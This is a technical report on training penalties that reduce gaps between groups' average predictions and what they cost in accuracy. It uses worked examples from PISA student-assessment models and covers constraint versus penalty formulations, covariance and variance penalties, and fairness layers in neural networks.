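# Penalties on differences between groups' average predictions, and their cost to accuracy

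## Scores, groups and average predictions

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to change that treatment. A model may, on average, give women lower credit scores than men, or predict that children from poor families will answer fewer questions correctly than children from rich ones. Some fairness methods reduce such differences by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with the gap between the groups' averages. Training then gives up some fit to the data to bring the averages closer together. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) built a family of related penalties for models that predict quantities, and credited earlier work by Calders and colleagues with bringing the goal of equal means into regression.

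### Scores and how to grade them

A score is the number a model outputs for a person, before anyone applies a cut-off. It may be a predicted quantity, such as a salary, or a predicted probability, such as the chance that a student answers a question correctly. A cut-off turns the score into a decision. For example, a lender might approve a loan if the predicted chance of repayment is above 0.9.

Scores are usually judged by squared error, which is the squared difference between the outcome and the score, averaged over people. Suppose that 60% of the students with a certain record of past answers get the next question right, with a right answer coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Giving all of them a score of 0.6 produces an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest that any single score can achieve. A score of 0.7 produces 0.25 and a score of 1 produces 0.40. *Classification*,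 a chapter of an online textbook on fair machine learning, explains that in general the score with the lowest expected squared error is the expected outcome given the inputs. This score is the best unconstrained predictor. The extra expected loss of any other predictor is its excess risk, which is 0.01 for the score of 0.7.

Classification accuracy, the share of cases in which the decision after the cut-off matches the outcome, is a cruder measure. With a cut-off at 0.5, scores of 0.6 and 0.7 lead to the same decision, so accuracy does not reflect the difference between them. It also makes a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. In the textbook's example, a model that always predicts no traffic death is almost always right but useless for judging anyone's risk.

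AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. But raising one group's scores relative to another's can change it, even if the order within each group stays the same.

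A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or family wealth, used to group people for a fairness check. The group mean is the average score in one group, and the mean gap is the difference between two group means. The outcome gap is the same difference computed from recorded outcomes instead of scores; for yes-or-no outcomes, it is the difference in base rates. Mean parity holds when all group means are equal. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) calls this mean demographic parity. Statistical parity is stricter and requires the whole distribution of scores or decisions to be the same in every group.

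### An example from school tests

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is the OECD's recurring test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2015 round covered more than 500,000 students in 73 countries and regions, according to *Optimizing Student Ability Assessment* (2024). Students also answer questions about their homes, and the OECD uses some of the answers to compute an index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS). Its three components are parents' occupations, parents' education and possessions in the home, according to *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong* (Pedro, 2026), a blog post about a later change in how PISA measures home possessions.

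Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis*, used the 2015 answers of 8,485 Australian students, about 250,000 answers to 184 questions. They sorted the students by ESCS into disadvantaged, general and advantaged groups, or in plainer words poor, average and wealthy. They then trained two existing neural models, NCD and KaNCD, which estimate from a student's past answers what the student has mastered and predict whether the next answer will be right. They also built a fairness-aware model of their own on top of these. The ordinary models did this:

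| | Poor | Average | Wealthy | Wealthy minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded share correct | 47.36% | 54.48% | 64.34% | 16.98 points |
| NCD, mean score | 51.40% | 58.61% | 67.89% | 16.49 points |
| KaNCD, mean score | 47.78% | 55.89% | 66.43% | 18.65 points |

Group shares of 25, 50 and 25% reproduce the overall Australian rate of 55.16% and both models' overall averages. These shares fit the OECD convention of counting the bottom quarter of a country's students on ESCS as disadvantaged.

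Zhang and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that ordinary models overestimate advantaged students. The figures only partly support this. NCD overestimates all three groups by about four points, and its predicted gap between them is slightly smaller than the recorded gap. KaNCD widens the gap by 1.7 points. But both models preserve the order of the groups, and neither received family wealth as an input.

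Wealthier students have more right answers in the answer log, which is the model's input. A model that gives higher scores to students with more right answers will therefore give wealthier students higher scores on average. A model that predicted every answer perfectly would reproduce the recorded gap exactly. So a higher average score for wealthier students does not, alone, show that a model is inferring students' wealth.

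Adding ESCS, the measure of family wealth, as an input raised AUC from 0.7868 to 0.7911 for NCD and from 0.8017 to 0.8076 for KaNCD. These gains are small, so the logged answers already contained most of the information that family wealth could add to the prediction. Leaving ESCS out still had a benefit, because NCD's hit rate (the share of truly correct answers that it predicted as correct) varied about twice as much between groups when ESCS was included.

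Other inputs can carry the same information as the sensitive attribute. In the PISA data, the number of books at home correlates with ESCS at 0.416, owning more than one tablet at 0.402 and having an internet link at 0.308. Each input predicts ESCS only weakly, but together they predict it better. In the textbook's example, a visit to one particular website is weak evidence of whether the visitor is a woman, while a long list of visits can be strong evidence. In a large set of inputs the sensitive attribute is usually redundant, and a model trained without it will reproduce much the same pattern from the other inputs. Deleting the sensitive attribute is therefore a poor way to close a mean gap.

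### The case for pulling averages together, and the worry

One reason to want a model to depart from the recorded pattern is that the pattern may reflect unequal opportunity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in test results to better support, such as more books and easier access to a computer, and not to family wealth as such. On this view, a score that reproduces the gap treats unequal opportunity as though it were a fact about the child. The records may also be wrong, if whoever produced them judged some groups more harshly than others. The textbook chapter warns that practitioners often train models on outcomes that reflect existing inequality and injustice.

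The gap seen in the 2015 round also appeared in 2025. Across OECD member countries, advantaged students scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged students (OECD, 2026), a difference that OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) equated with about four years of learning.

The other reason is that predictions affect how resources are distributed. Lenders use scores to set terms, and job sites use them to suggest salaries. Petrulionyte and colleagues give both as settings where one might want comparable averages across demographic groups. In teaching, a prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, point out that tutoring software that picks a student's next exercise also affects what that student can learn later. If the software starts from a low estimate and assigns easy work, the estimate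 may come true.

However, if average outcomes differ between groups, equal average scores must be wrong for at least one group. Suppose a model gave the three Australian groups the same mean score, 55.16%. On average, its scores would be 7.8 points too high for the poor students, 0.7 too high for the middle group and 9.2 too low for the wealthy. No other shared average would be right for every group, because the average outcome is 47.36% for the poor students and 64.34% for the wealthy.

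Whether the error hurts students depends on what the score is used for. Hounzinhin and colleagues consider a tutor that offers help when predicted success is low. Equalising the averages makes struggling students look better than they are, so they get less help and exercises that are too hard, and their practice stops before they have mastered the skill. Zhang and colleagues want a model to pick out the strongest students from disadvantaged homes, so that these students get a chance at higher levels of education. A score that is too low is the harmful mistake there, because it can deny a student that chance. This difference in how scores are used largely explains why the two papers, both about student models, lean in opposite directions.

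Hounzinhin and colleagues conclude that predictions should describe students as they are, including the gap between groups, and that fairness should be addressed when deciding who gets help. This seems right for a tutor, where prediction and decision are separate steps. It is harder to apply where the score largely determines the decision, as when a lender sets an interest rate directly from a credit score.

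### Three places to intervene

Somebody who does want closer averages can act on the data, on the training or on the finished scores.

Acting on the data means changing the records before they reach any model, for example by giving some records more weight or by transforming the inputs so that they no longer carry the sensitive attribute. If the transformed inputs are independent of the attribute, any fixed rule trained on them produces scores that are independent of it too, whatever the later task. But the transformation can also remove useful information, since inputs that reveal the group often help to predict the outcome. Zhang and colleagues object that reweighting conflicts with a basic assumption of student assessment models, that a student answers a given exercise only once.

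Penalties on group averages act on training by changing the quantity that the training procedure minimises. According to the textbook chapter, this approach can give the most useful predictor because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. It requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline, and a method often works only with certain kinds of model.

Adjusting a model's scores after it has produced them requires neither retraining nor any knowledge of how the model works. With KaNCD, one could add 8.7 points to every poor student's score and 0.6 to every score in the middle group, and subtract 9.9 from every wealthy student's, which would make all three means 56.5%. But this adjustment openly uses each student's family wealth at the moment of prediction, so two students with identical answers get different scores if they are in different wealth groups. People commonly object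 to this, and whoever applies the model must know every student's group.

### Penalties and constraints

Within training there are two ways to write the demand down. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f, for instance its squared error, and let D(f) be some measure of how far apart the group means are. A penalty adds them up:

minimise L(f) + λ · D(f).

The penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of disparity counts against a unit of loss. At λ = 0 fairness plays no part, and a larger λ pulls the means closer. A hard constraint instead fixes the permitted disparity in advance:

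minimise L(f), subject to D(f) ≤ ε.

Here ε is in the same units as the disparity. If D is the absolute mean gap, a limit such as "no more than two points between poor and wealthy students" fully specifies the constraint, and anyone can check afterwards whether the model meets it. An outsider can't tell from "λ = 5" how large the resulting gap will be.

The constrained and penalised forms are largely equivalent when L and D are both convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global one). Under mild conditions, each attainable ε then has a matching λ for which the constrained solution also minimises the penalised sum. Berk and colleagues chose convex penalties for linear and logistic regression, so they could trace the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy by raising λ step by step.

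Neural networks come with no such assurance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example of what can go wrong. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε somewhere between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x within the limit, arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than it needs to be. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives the right answer.

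Their practical test is close to this report's subject because it constrained an average prediction, requiring a classifier's mean predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. Every penalty weight they tried either fell short of 70% or overshot it and lost accuracy. A Lagrangian method worked. It is in effect a penalty whose weight changes during training, rising while the model violates the constraint and falling once the model satisfies it with room to spare.

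Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability. A team that must keep a fairness gap at zero can lower the penalty weight λ a little, gain some accuracy, and describe the change as ordinary tuning, whereas loosening a constraint's tolerance ε visibly changes the requirement. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in a penalised model is opaque, but grants that hard constraints are more difficult to optimise.

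Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties when close averages are a preference to weigh against others rather than a fixed requirement. They also concede that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it when applied to new people. In practice, a penalty can work much like a constraint. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) includes a penalty method that uses held-out data to find the smallest λ that satisfies the fairness limit.

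A model that gives everybody the same score brings the fairness term to zero in both forms, as Berk and colleagues observe of their own penalties, but such a model is worthless. A term based only on group averages can reach zero without identical scores, since scores can still differ within each group.

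## Penalising the gap between two groups' average predictions

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression with constraints on how much an attribute such as gender can influence the predictions. One constraint makes the groups' mean predictions equal, and another constrains the residuals. For each, they derived the best-fitting model by algebra, without an iterative search. They tried their method on crime prediction and on "batch effects", which are spurious differences between batches of data.

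### The least-squares solution

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results, so its mean gap depends only on the groups' average inputs. Let v be the average inputs of group 1 minus those of group 0, and let β be the coefficients. The mean gap is vᵀβ, and mean parity is the single linear equation vᵀβ = 0.

Let β̂ be the ordinary least-squares coefficients, Δ̂ = vᵀβ̂ the gap they produce, and S = XᵀX/n the matrix of average products of the inputs. Moving from β̂ to other coefficients β raises the average squared error on the training data by (β − β̂)ᵀS(β − β̂). Minimising this increase subject to vᵀβ = 0 gives

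β = β̂ − (Δ̂ / k) · S⁻¹v, with k = vᵀS⁻¹v.

Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, derive the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose a model predicts a student's test result from two uncorrelated inputs, past answers and books at home, each measured in standard deviations. Ordinary least squares gives 10 points per standard deviation of past answers and 2 points per standard deviation of books. Wealthy students average 0.6 standard deviations more than poor students on past answers and 0.9 more on books, so the mean gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 points. Here k = 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17, and the formula subtracts 4 from the first coefficient and 6 from the second. The new coefficients are 6 for past answers and −4 for books, which makes the mean gap zero.

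The model now lowers a student's predicted score for owning books, because books separate the groups better than they predict results. The group averages don't show that a poor student with many books loses points, while a wealthy student with few books gains them.

Up to a scale factor, S⁻¹v contains the coefficients of a regression that predicts group membership from the inputs. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any model that doesn't take the group label as an input. They show that the most accurate way to close the gap is to shift each person's score from the best unconstrained predictor in proportion to q − p, where q is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group 1 and p is that group's share of the population. This lowers the scores of people whose inputs are typical of the higher-scoring group, whichever group they belong to.

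The formula equalises the groups' average predictions in the training sample, but new people may differ from those in the sample. Du and colleagues tested this on three datasets after hiding the outcomes for a non-random part of the training data. The constrained regression met its target on the remaining training data, but a gap reappeared on the test data. They reduced the gap by also modelling which outcomes were missing.

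### From the constraint to a penalty

The penalised version replaces the equation with a price. Writing m₁ and m₀ for the two group means, the usual objectives are

minimise L(f) + λ · (m₁ − m₀)²

and

minimise L(f) + λ · |m₁ − m₀|.

In *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) use the absolute-value form as a baseline and note that researchers often propose it.

In linear regression, the two forms of the penalty shrink the gap differently as λ grows. With the squared penalty, the remaining gap is Δ̂ / (1 + λk), so no finite λ closes it. In the example with books, λ = 1 cuts the gap from 7.8 points to 3.6, and λ = 10 cuts it to 0.6. With the absolute value, the gap falls linearly, as Δ̂ − λk/2, and reaches zero at λ = 2Δ̂/k, or about 13.3 in the example. Increasing λ beyond that point has no effect.

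This is because the squared penalty flattens out near zero, so the last bit of gap is hardly worth removing. The absolute value keeps the same slope all the way to zero, but its sharp corner there can make ordinary gradient training overshoot back and forth. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) derives the same kind of proportional shrinkage for a stricter goal. Under a squared limit on the differences between two groups' scores at every rank, the best solution multiplies all those differences by 1/(1 + λ).

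### One training step

Neural networks rarely allow a formula, so training proceeds in small steps on batches of examples. For each batch, the procedure computes the scores, averages them within each group, and adds λ times the squared gap to the loss. It then asks how the total would change if each score rose slightly. Write Δ for the batch gap m₁ − m₀, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of people from each group. The derivative of the squared penalty is

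+2λΔ/n₁ for everyone in group 1, and −2λΔ/n₀ for everyone in group 0.

Training moves scores against the derivative, so if group 1 has the higher mean, the penalty pushes all of its scores down and all of group 0's scores up. The push is the same size for everyone in a group because the derivative doesn't depend on the recorded outcomes. It is stronger in the smaller group because each member's score has more weight in the group's mean. The absolute-value penalty pushes scores in the same directions, by λ/n₁ in group 1 and λ/n₀ in group 0, whatever the size of the gap.

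In an example batch of four students, λ = 1 and the step size is 0.1. The model scores students A and C exactly right, B ten points too high and D ten points too low.

| | Recorded result | Score before | After one step | At the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wealthy) | 80 | 80 | 77 | 72 |
| B (wealthy) | 60 | 70 | 66.5 | 52 |
| C (poor) | 50 | 50 | 53 | 58 |
| D (poor) | 50 | 40 | 43.5 | 58 |
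| Mean gap | 20 | 30 | 23.5 | 4 |

The accuracy term doesn't change the scores of A and C, and it moves those of B and D half a point each towards their recorded results. The penalty moves all four scores by three points, so A and C, whose scores were right, now have errors. The last column shows where repeated steps would end if each score could move freely. Every wealthy student's score is then 8 points too low and every poor student's is 8 points too high, including those of B and D, whose original errors were in the opposite direction.

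A real model can't move each student's score separately, because the step changes parameters that all students share. If the model doesn't see students' groups, two students with identical inputs always get the same score. So although the penalty pushes every score in a group equally, the scores move by different amounts, as in the books example.

Estimating the gap from a batch also introduces noise. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points and a batch contains 16 students from each group, the batch gap has a standard deviation of about 7 points even when the true gap is zero. The squared penalty then averages 50 instead of 0. This surplus is the sum of the within-group variances, each divided by the number of students in that group. Training can lower it by reducing the spread of scores within each group, which doesn't narrow the true gap. Larger batches make the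 surplus smaller.

### The covariance form

Some methods penalise the covariance between group membership and the score, which is the same thing up to a constant. Let G be 1 for people in group 1 and 0 for the rest, let p be the share of people with G = 1, and let s be the score. The average of G × s is p·m₁, and the overall mean score is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Therefore

Cov(G, s) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

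The covariance is zero exactly when the group means are equal.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, put this covariance into the training of classifiers. They wanted to satisfy the "80% rule", a test supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the rate of favourable decisions in one group must be at least 80% of the rate in the other. That ratio is awkward to optimise, because small changes in a model alter no decision at all until somebody crosses the cut-off. As a stand-in they limited the covariance between group membership and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, the line at which the decision flips:

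−c ≤ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Here zᵢ is the person's group label, z̄ is the average label, and d(xᵢ) is the distance, positive on the favourable side. By the identity above, this limits the gap between the groups' average distances to c / (p(1 − p)). *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) makes the same conversion. The same c therefore allows a larger gap when one group is small. With c = 0.01, the gap can be up to 0.04 if the groups are equal in size, but up to 0.11 if one group is a 10% minority.

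In logistic regression, the distance that Zafar and colleagues use is the log-odds, the raw sum that the model later converts into a probability. Equal mean log-odds don't imply equal mean probabilities. If two people both have log-odds of 1, their mean probability is 0.73. If two others have log-odds of 4 and −2, their mean log-odds are also 1, but their mean probability is 0.55. Equal mean distances also don't guarantee that both groups will receive favourable decisions at the same rate after a cut-off is applied, which was the original aim. Buyl and De Bie point out that equal mean probabilities do give equal expected rates if an institution draws each decision at random, using the predicted probability as the chance of a favourable one.

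Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimising the absolute covariance subject to a training loss of at most (1 + γ) times the unconstrained minimum. This suits an organisation that can say how much accuracy it is willing to give up but has no target for the gap. The idea is similar to "business necessity" in US discrimination law, which lets an employer justify some disparity if its performance requirements allow no smaller one.

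### Weighting pairs by outcome

Berk and colleagues build their penalties from pairs of people, one from each group. Each pair has a weight a(yᵢ, yⱼ) that is larger when the two recorded outcomes are closer. Their group penalty averages the weighted score differences and then squares the result:

group penalty = [average over pairs of a(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (sᵢ − sⱼ)]².

If every weight is the same constant, the average difference over all pairs is that constant times (m₁ − m₀), so the penalty is again the squared mean gap.

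Their experiments used other weights. For yes-or-no outcomes, a pair counted only if both people had the same outcome. For quantities, the weight was exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²), with outcomes measured in standard deviations, so it fell from 1 for equal outcomes to 0.37 for outcomes one standard deviation apart and 0.02 for two. With the yes-or-no weights, a model that predicts every outcome perfectly has no penalty, because people with the same outcome get the same score. But under the equal-means penalty, a perfect predictor of the Australian PISA answers would still be penalised for the full recorded gap of 17 points between wealthy and poor students. The accuracy losses that Berk and colleagues measured are therefore not direct measurements of the accuracy lost to mean parity.

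Their individual penalty squares each difference before averaging:

individual penalty = average over pairs of a(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (sᵢ − sⱼ)².

Under the individual penalty, differences between people can't cancel. Suppose four people have the same outcome, and the scores are 70 and 30 in one group and 50 and 50 in the other. Both means are 50, so the group penalty is zero. But every cross-group pair differs by 20 points, so with weights of 1 the individual penalty is 400. When all weights are 1, the individual penalty equals the squared gap between the group means plus the variance of scores within each group. It therefore increases when a model's scores vary more within a group, even if the group means stay the same. For yes-or-no outcomes, Berk and colleagues add a hybrid penalty, which lets differences cancel among people with the same outcome but not between the two outcomes.

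### Convexity and the constant predictor

All these penalties are convex in the coefficients of a linear model, because the mean gap is a linear function of the coefficients and the square or absolute value of a linear function is convex. Adding a convex loss keeps the objective convex. For logistic regression, this holds if the penalty acts on the log-odds, as in the work of Zafar and colleagues and of Berk and colleagues. A penalty on mean predicted probabilities is generally not convex, because the function that converts log-odds to probabilities is S-shaped. In a neural network, the penalty is still convex in the scores but not in the parameters that produce them.

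Berk and colleagues describe models that move towards a constant score for everybody as λ grows. The individual penalty pushes models that way because it generally reaches zero only when scores stop varying. In linear regression, the group penalty is much less demanding because it constrains only one direction in the space of coefficients. As λ grows without limit, the equal-means version approaches the constrained solution of Calders and colleagues, which in the example with books still gives 6 points per standard deviation of past answers.

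### Correlation instead of a gap

The mean gap depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score's distance from the overall mean halves the gap. Squared error discourages such squeezing, but AUC doesn't register it. For this reason Buyl and De Bie evaluate models by the correlation between group and score, not the covariance. For two groups the squared correlation is

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)² / Var(s),

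which stays the same when all scores shrink together.

*Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, 2018) turns this quantity into a constraint and extends it to several attributes, including numerical ones such as age. The method subtracts from each ordinary input the part that the sensitive attributes predict linearly. The model then has one part based on the sensitive attributes and another based on the adjusted inputs, and the constraint caps the share of score variance that comes from the first part. The cap ranges from 0, which removes that part entirely, to 1, which has no effect. With one sensitive attribute, the share equals the squared correlation between that attribute and the score.

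Dividing by the variance makes the problem non-convex, because a mixture of two models that each satisfy the cap can violate it. But Komiyama and colleagues prove that a related convex problem has the same optimum, so standard software can solve it exactly. Their model needs each person's sensitive attributes at prediction time, unless the cap is 0 and the inputs have already been cleaned. *Fair Regression* (2019) groups this method with that of Calders and colleagues as limited forms of independence, since both control a few averages or correlations and don't constrain the rest of the score distribution.

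### Enforcing the limit exactly

For linear regression, *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives a closed-form solution. With the multipliers fixed, this can be read as a penalised fit, but the paper warns that arbitrarily chosen multipliers may not satisfy the fairness limit. For neural networks, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* adds a final layer that satisfies the limit on each large batch while changing the scores as little as possible, measured by squared distance.

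When the layer limits a single gap Δ between two groups and Δ exceeds the tolerance ε, it lowers every score in group 1 by (Δ − ε) · n₀/n and raises every score in group 0 by (Δ − ε) · n₁/n, where n is the batch size. The original four students had a gap of 30 points, so with a tolerance of 2 the layer would subtract 14 points from A and B and add 14 to C and D. One could make the same correction after training, but a network trained with the layer learns scores that work well once corrected. The layer also removes from the gradients any component that would only widen a gap already at the limit.

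Requiring equality in every small batch would be too strict, so the paper's method adjusts a penalty weight during prediction, much as the Lagrangian method of Ramirez and colleagues does during training. This guarantees the limit only on average over many batches.

The paper compared the layer with penalty training and with correction after ordinary training:

| Test | Fairness layer | Correction after training | Penalty |
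|---|---|---|---|
| Smile detection, accuracy (Swin-T network) | 91.8% | 88.8% | 50.1% |
| Over or under 30, accuracy (Swin-T network) | 80.8% | 76.5% | 55.1% |

The very poor results with the penalty are weak evidence about how moderate penalties would perform. The limits on the gap in mean log-odds were very tight, at 0.001 and 0.0001, and the search for λ put meeting them first, so it chose weights so large that the accuracy term had little effect. The limits could be met without such large losses, since an ordinary network corrected afterwards met them with 88.8% and 76.5% accuracy. In a separate test on loan defaults, a deliberately huge penalty made the model predict the same class for every business.

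A comparison on 32 synthetic regression datasets, with a gap limit of 0.05, is more informative. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of them, depending on batch sizes. Its median improvement over the alternatives was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and 20% with batches of 256. The penalty methods often exceeded the limit on new data, even though λ was chosen using validation data. With batches of 2,000 they exceeded it 11 times, and in seven of those cases the gap was about seven times the limit or more. The layer did worse than the alternatives on six to eight datasets where the scores also had to stay within a narrow range.

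To provide its guarantee, the layer needs group labels at prediction time, as does any group-by-group adjustment of finished scores. A person's score can also depend on who else is in the batch. These accuracy figures don't reflect either drawback. A model trained with a penalty needs group labels only during training, so an institution can still use it when it is not allowed to ask for new applicants' group labels or act on them in scoring.

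## Penalising the variance of three or more group averages

Two groups have one gap between their average predictions, but three groups have three gaps and ten groups have 45, so a penalty on several groups has to combine the gaps into one number. How it combines them affects which groups' predictions change in training and whether the averages can become exactly equal.

### Measuring the spread of several averages

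Take K groups with mean scores m₁ to m_K, where group k makes up a share pₖ of the population. Let μ be the plain average of the K group means, and m̄ the overall mean score, in which larger groups count for more. The usual measures of spread are:

- the largest gap, which is the highest group mean minus the lowest;
- the sum of squared pairwise gaps, Σ (mᵢ − mⱼ)², counting each pair once;
- the unweighted variance, (1/K) · Σ (mₖ − μ)²;
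- the size-weighted variance, Σ pₖ(mₖ − m̄)²;
- the standard deviation, which is the square root of either variance.

The sum of squared pairwise gaps is always K² times the unweighted variance. To prove it, count every pair twice and expand the squares:

Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ − mⱼ)² = 2K · Σ mₖ² − 2 · (Σ mₖ)² = 2K² · [(1/K) · Σ mₖ² − μ²].

The bracket is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the unweighted variance. Halving both sides, so that each pair counts once, gives the result. With three groups, penalising the pairwise sum with weight 1 is therefore the same as penalising the unweighted variance with weight 9. The size-weighted variance equals Σ pᵢpⱼ(mᵢ − mⱼ)², again counting each pair once. For two groups this is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)², the squared mean gap times a constant.

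Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K when it computes a variance. For three groups, this makes the variance 1.5 times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1.5.

For the three Australian groups in the PISA data, with shares of 25, 50 and 25%, the measures are as follows, in percentage points or squared percentage points:

| | Recorded share correct | NCD scores | KaNCD scores |
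|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 16.98 | 16.49 | 18.65 |
| Sum of squared pairwise gaps | 436.2 | 410.0 | 524.7 |
| Unweighted variance | 48.5 | 45.6 | 58.3 |
| Size-weighted variance | 36.5 | 34.3 | 43.8 |
| Standard deviation, unweighted | 6.96 | 6.75 | 7.64 |
| Standard deviation, size-weighted | 6.04 | 5.85 | 6.62 |

By every measure, KaNCD's averages are furthest apart and NCD's are closest together. With three groups, at least the unweighted measures can disagree only slightly, because the unweighted standard deviation is between 0.41 and 0.47 of the largest gap wherever the middle group lies.

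With many groups, the largest gap between means can be large while their standard deviation is small. Suppose 18 of 20 groups have a mean of 55, one has 45 and one has 65. The largest gap is 20 points, but the unweighted standard deviation is only 3.2. A size-weighted penalty can also be small while a small group remains far from the rest. If a 1% minority has a mean 20 points below everyone else's, the unweighted variance of the two means is 100, but the size-weighted variance is about 4.

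The measures also push scores differently in training. A penalty on the largest gap moves only the highest and lowest groups. A variance penalty pushes every group towards the average, in proportion to its distance. With the size-weighted variance, the push on each person depends only on how far their group is from the overall mean. With the unweighted variance, members of small groups get a stronger push. In the PISA data, a poor student's score would get twice the push of a middle-group student's if both groups were equally far from the average, because the middle group is twice as large.

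Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, built a software framework around such choices. They first divide each group's mean by the overall mean and subtract 1, so that a model cannot reduce the penalty just by scaling all its scores down. They then combine the absolute values of these relative gaps with a norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares, or with a smooth version of the maximum:

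smooth maximum = log [(1/K) · Σ exp(vₖ)],

where vₖ is the relative gap of group k. They proposed the smooth maximum because fairness evaluations often look only at the worst group. At gaps of ordinary size, though, it behaves much more like an average. The recorded PISA rates give relative gaps of 0.141, 0.012 and 0.166. Their maximum is 0.166 and their average 0.107, and the formula gives 0.109.

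Buyl and colleagues also tried penalising the smallest change to the scores that would make the group means equal. If the change is measured by squared distance, the smallest correction shifts every score in a group by the same amount, and the penalty is proportional to the size-weighted variance of the group means, as long as no score has to leave the range from 0 to 1. If it is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probabilities, the penalty pushes some people's scores harder than others, and in a group that scores too high it pushes the highest scores hardest. On four datasets, covering bank marketing, credit cards, law school and income, the divergence penalty and the smooth maximum both brought the groups' average predicted rates closer with little loss of AUC, and the divergence penalty did clearly better.

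Hard limits can be set on each gap separately, so the gaps between several groups don't need to be combined into one number. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* uses yes-or-no attributes and limits the gap for each one separately. Three wealth groups would need three such attributes, each comparing one group with everyone else. For the recorded PISA rates, those gaps are −10.4 points for the poor group, −1.4 for the middle group and +12.2 for the wealthy group. Limiting each to two points would still allow a three-point gap between poor and wealthy students, because each of those groups is compared with a set that includes the middle group.

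### Variance and standard deviation

A variance and its square root rank any set of models in the same order, but they work differently as penalties. To see why, suppose training can only add a constant to all the scores in a group, the starting scores have the right average in every group, and V is the size-weighted variance of those averages. Moving each group's mean by tₖ raises the average squared error by Σ pₖtₖ². For any given reduction in spread, shrinking every group's distance from the overall mean by the same factor adds the least squared error. If a fraction r of each distance remains, the squared error has risen by (1 − r)²V, the variance is r²V and the standard deviation is r√V.

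A variance penalty then minimises

(1 − r)²V + λr²V, which gives r = 1/(1 + λ).

The remaining standard deviation is √V/(1 + λ), which is above zero for every finite λ. A standard-deviation penalty minimises

(1 − r)²V + λr√V, which gives r = 1 − λ/(2√V).

Here the remaining standard deviation is √V − λ/2. It reaches zero at λ = 2√V, and any larger λ leaves the averages equal.

For the recorded PISA rates, √V is 6.04 points. A variance penalty with λ = 1 halves this to 3.02, and λ = 9 reduces it to 0.60. A standard-deviation penalty makes the three averages exactly equal once λ reaches about 12.1.

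The weight λ has no unit in a variance penalty, because squared error and variance are both in squared points. For a standard-deviation penalty, λ is in the units of the score, so the threshold of 12.1 becomes 0.121 if scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. Someone who copies a weight from another paper without checking its units can easily make the penalty a hundred times too strong or too weak.

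The squared and absolute mean gaps differ in the same way as the variance and standard deviation, because for two groups the standard deviation is a fixed multiple of the absolute gap. The standard deviation has no derivative where all the averages are equal, so gradient training can fail there. Programmers often add a small constant under the square root to prevent this, but the averages then end up only nearly equal.

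### A three-group penalty for student models

Zhang and colleagues' Path-Specific Causal Reasoning Framework (PSCRF) is a fairness-aware model for cognitive diagnosis, which means estimating from students' answers which concepts they have mastered. It uses this kind of penalty to reduce the spread of the average predictions for disadvantaged, general and advantaged students.

Since they attribute the gap in results to learning conditions and not to wealth as such, they want a diagnosis to take account of learning conditions but not of wealth. PSCRF tries to separate the two:

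1. One network turns a student's family status into a list of numbers, the sensitive representation.
2. A second network combines this list with a profile of the student, which the model learns from the student's answers. The output is the diagnostic representation.
3. A weighted mix of both representations gives an ordinary estimate of proficiency.
4. The model makes a second estimate, in which population averages replace everything that feeds the diagnostic representation. Only the direct influence of family status still varies between students. The model subtracts a multiple of this second estimate from the first, and the result is the debiased representation, from which it makes its final predictions.

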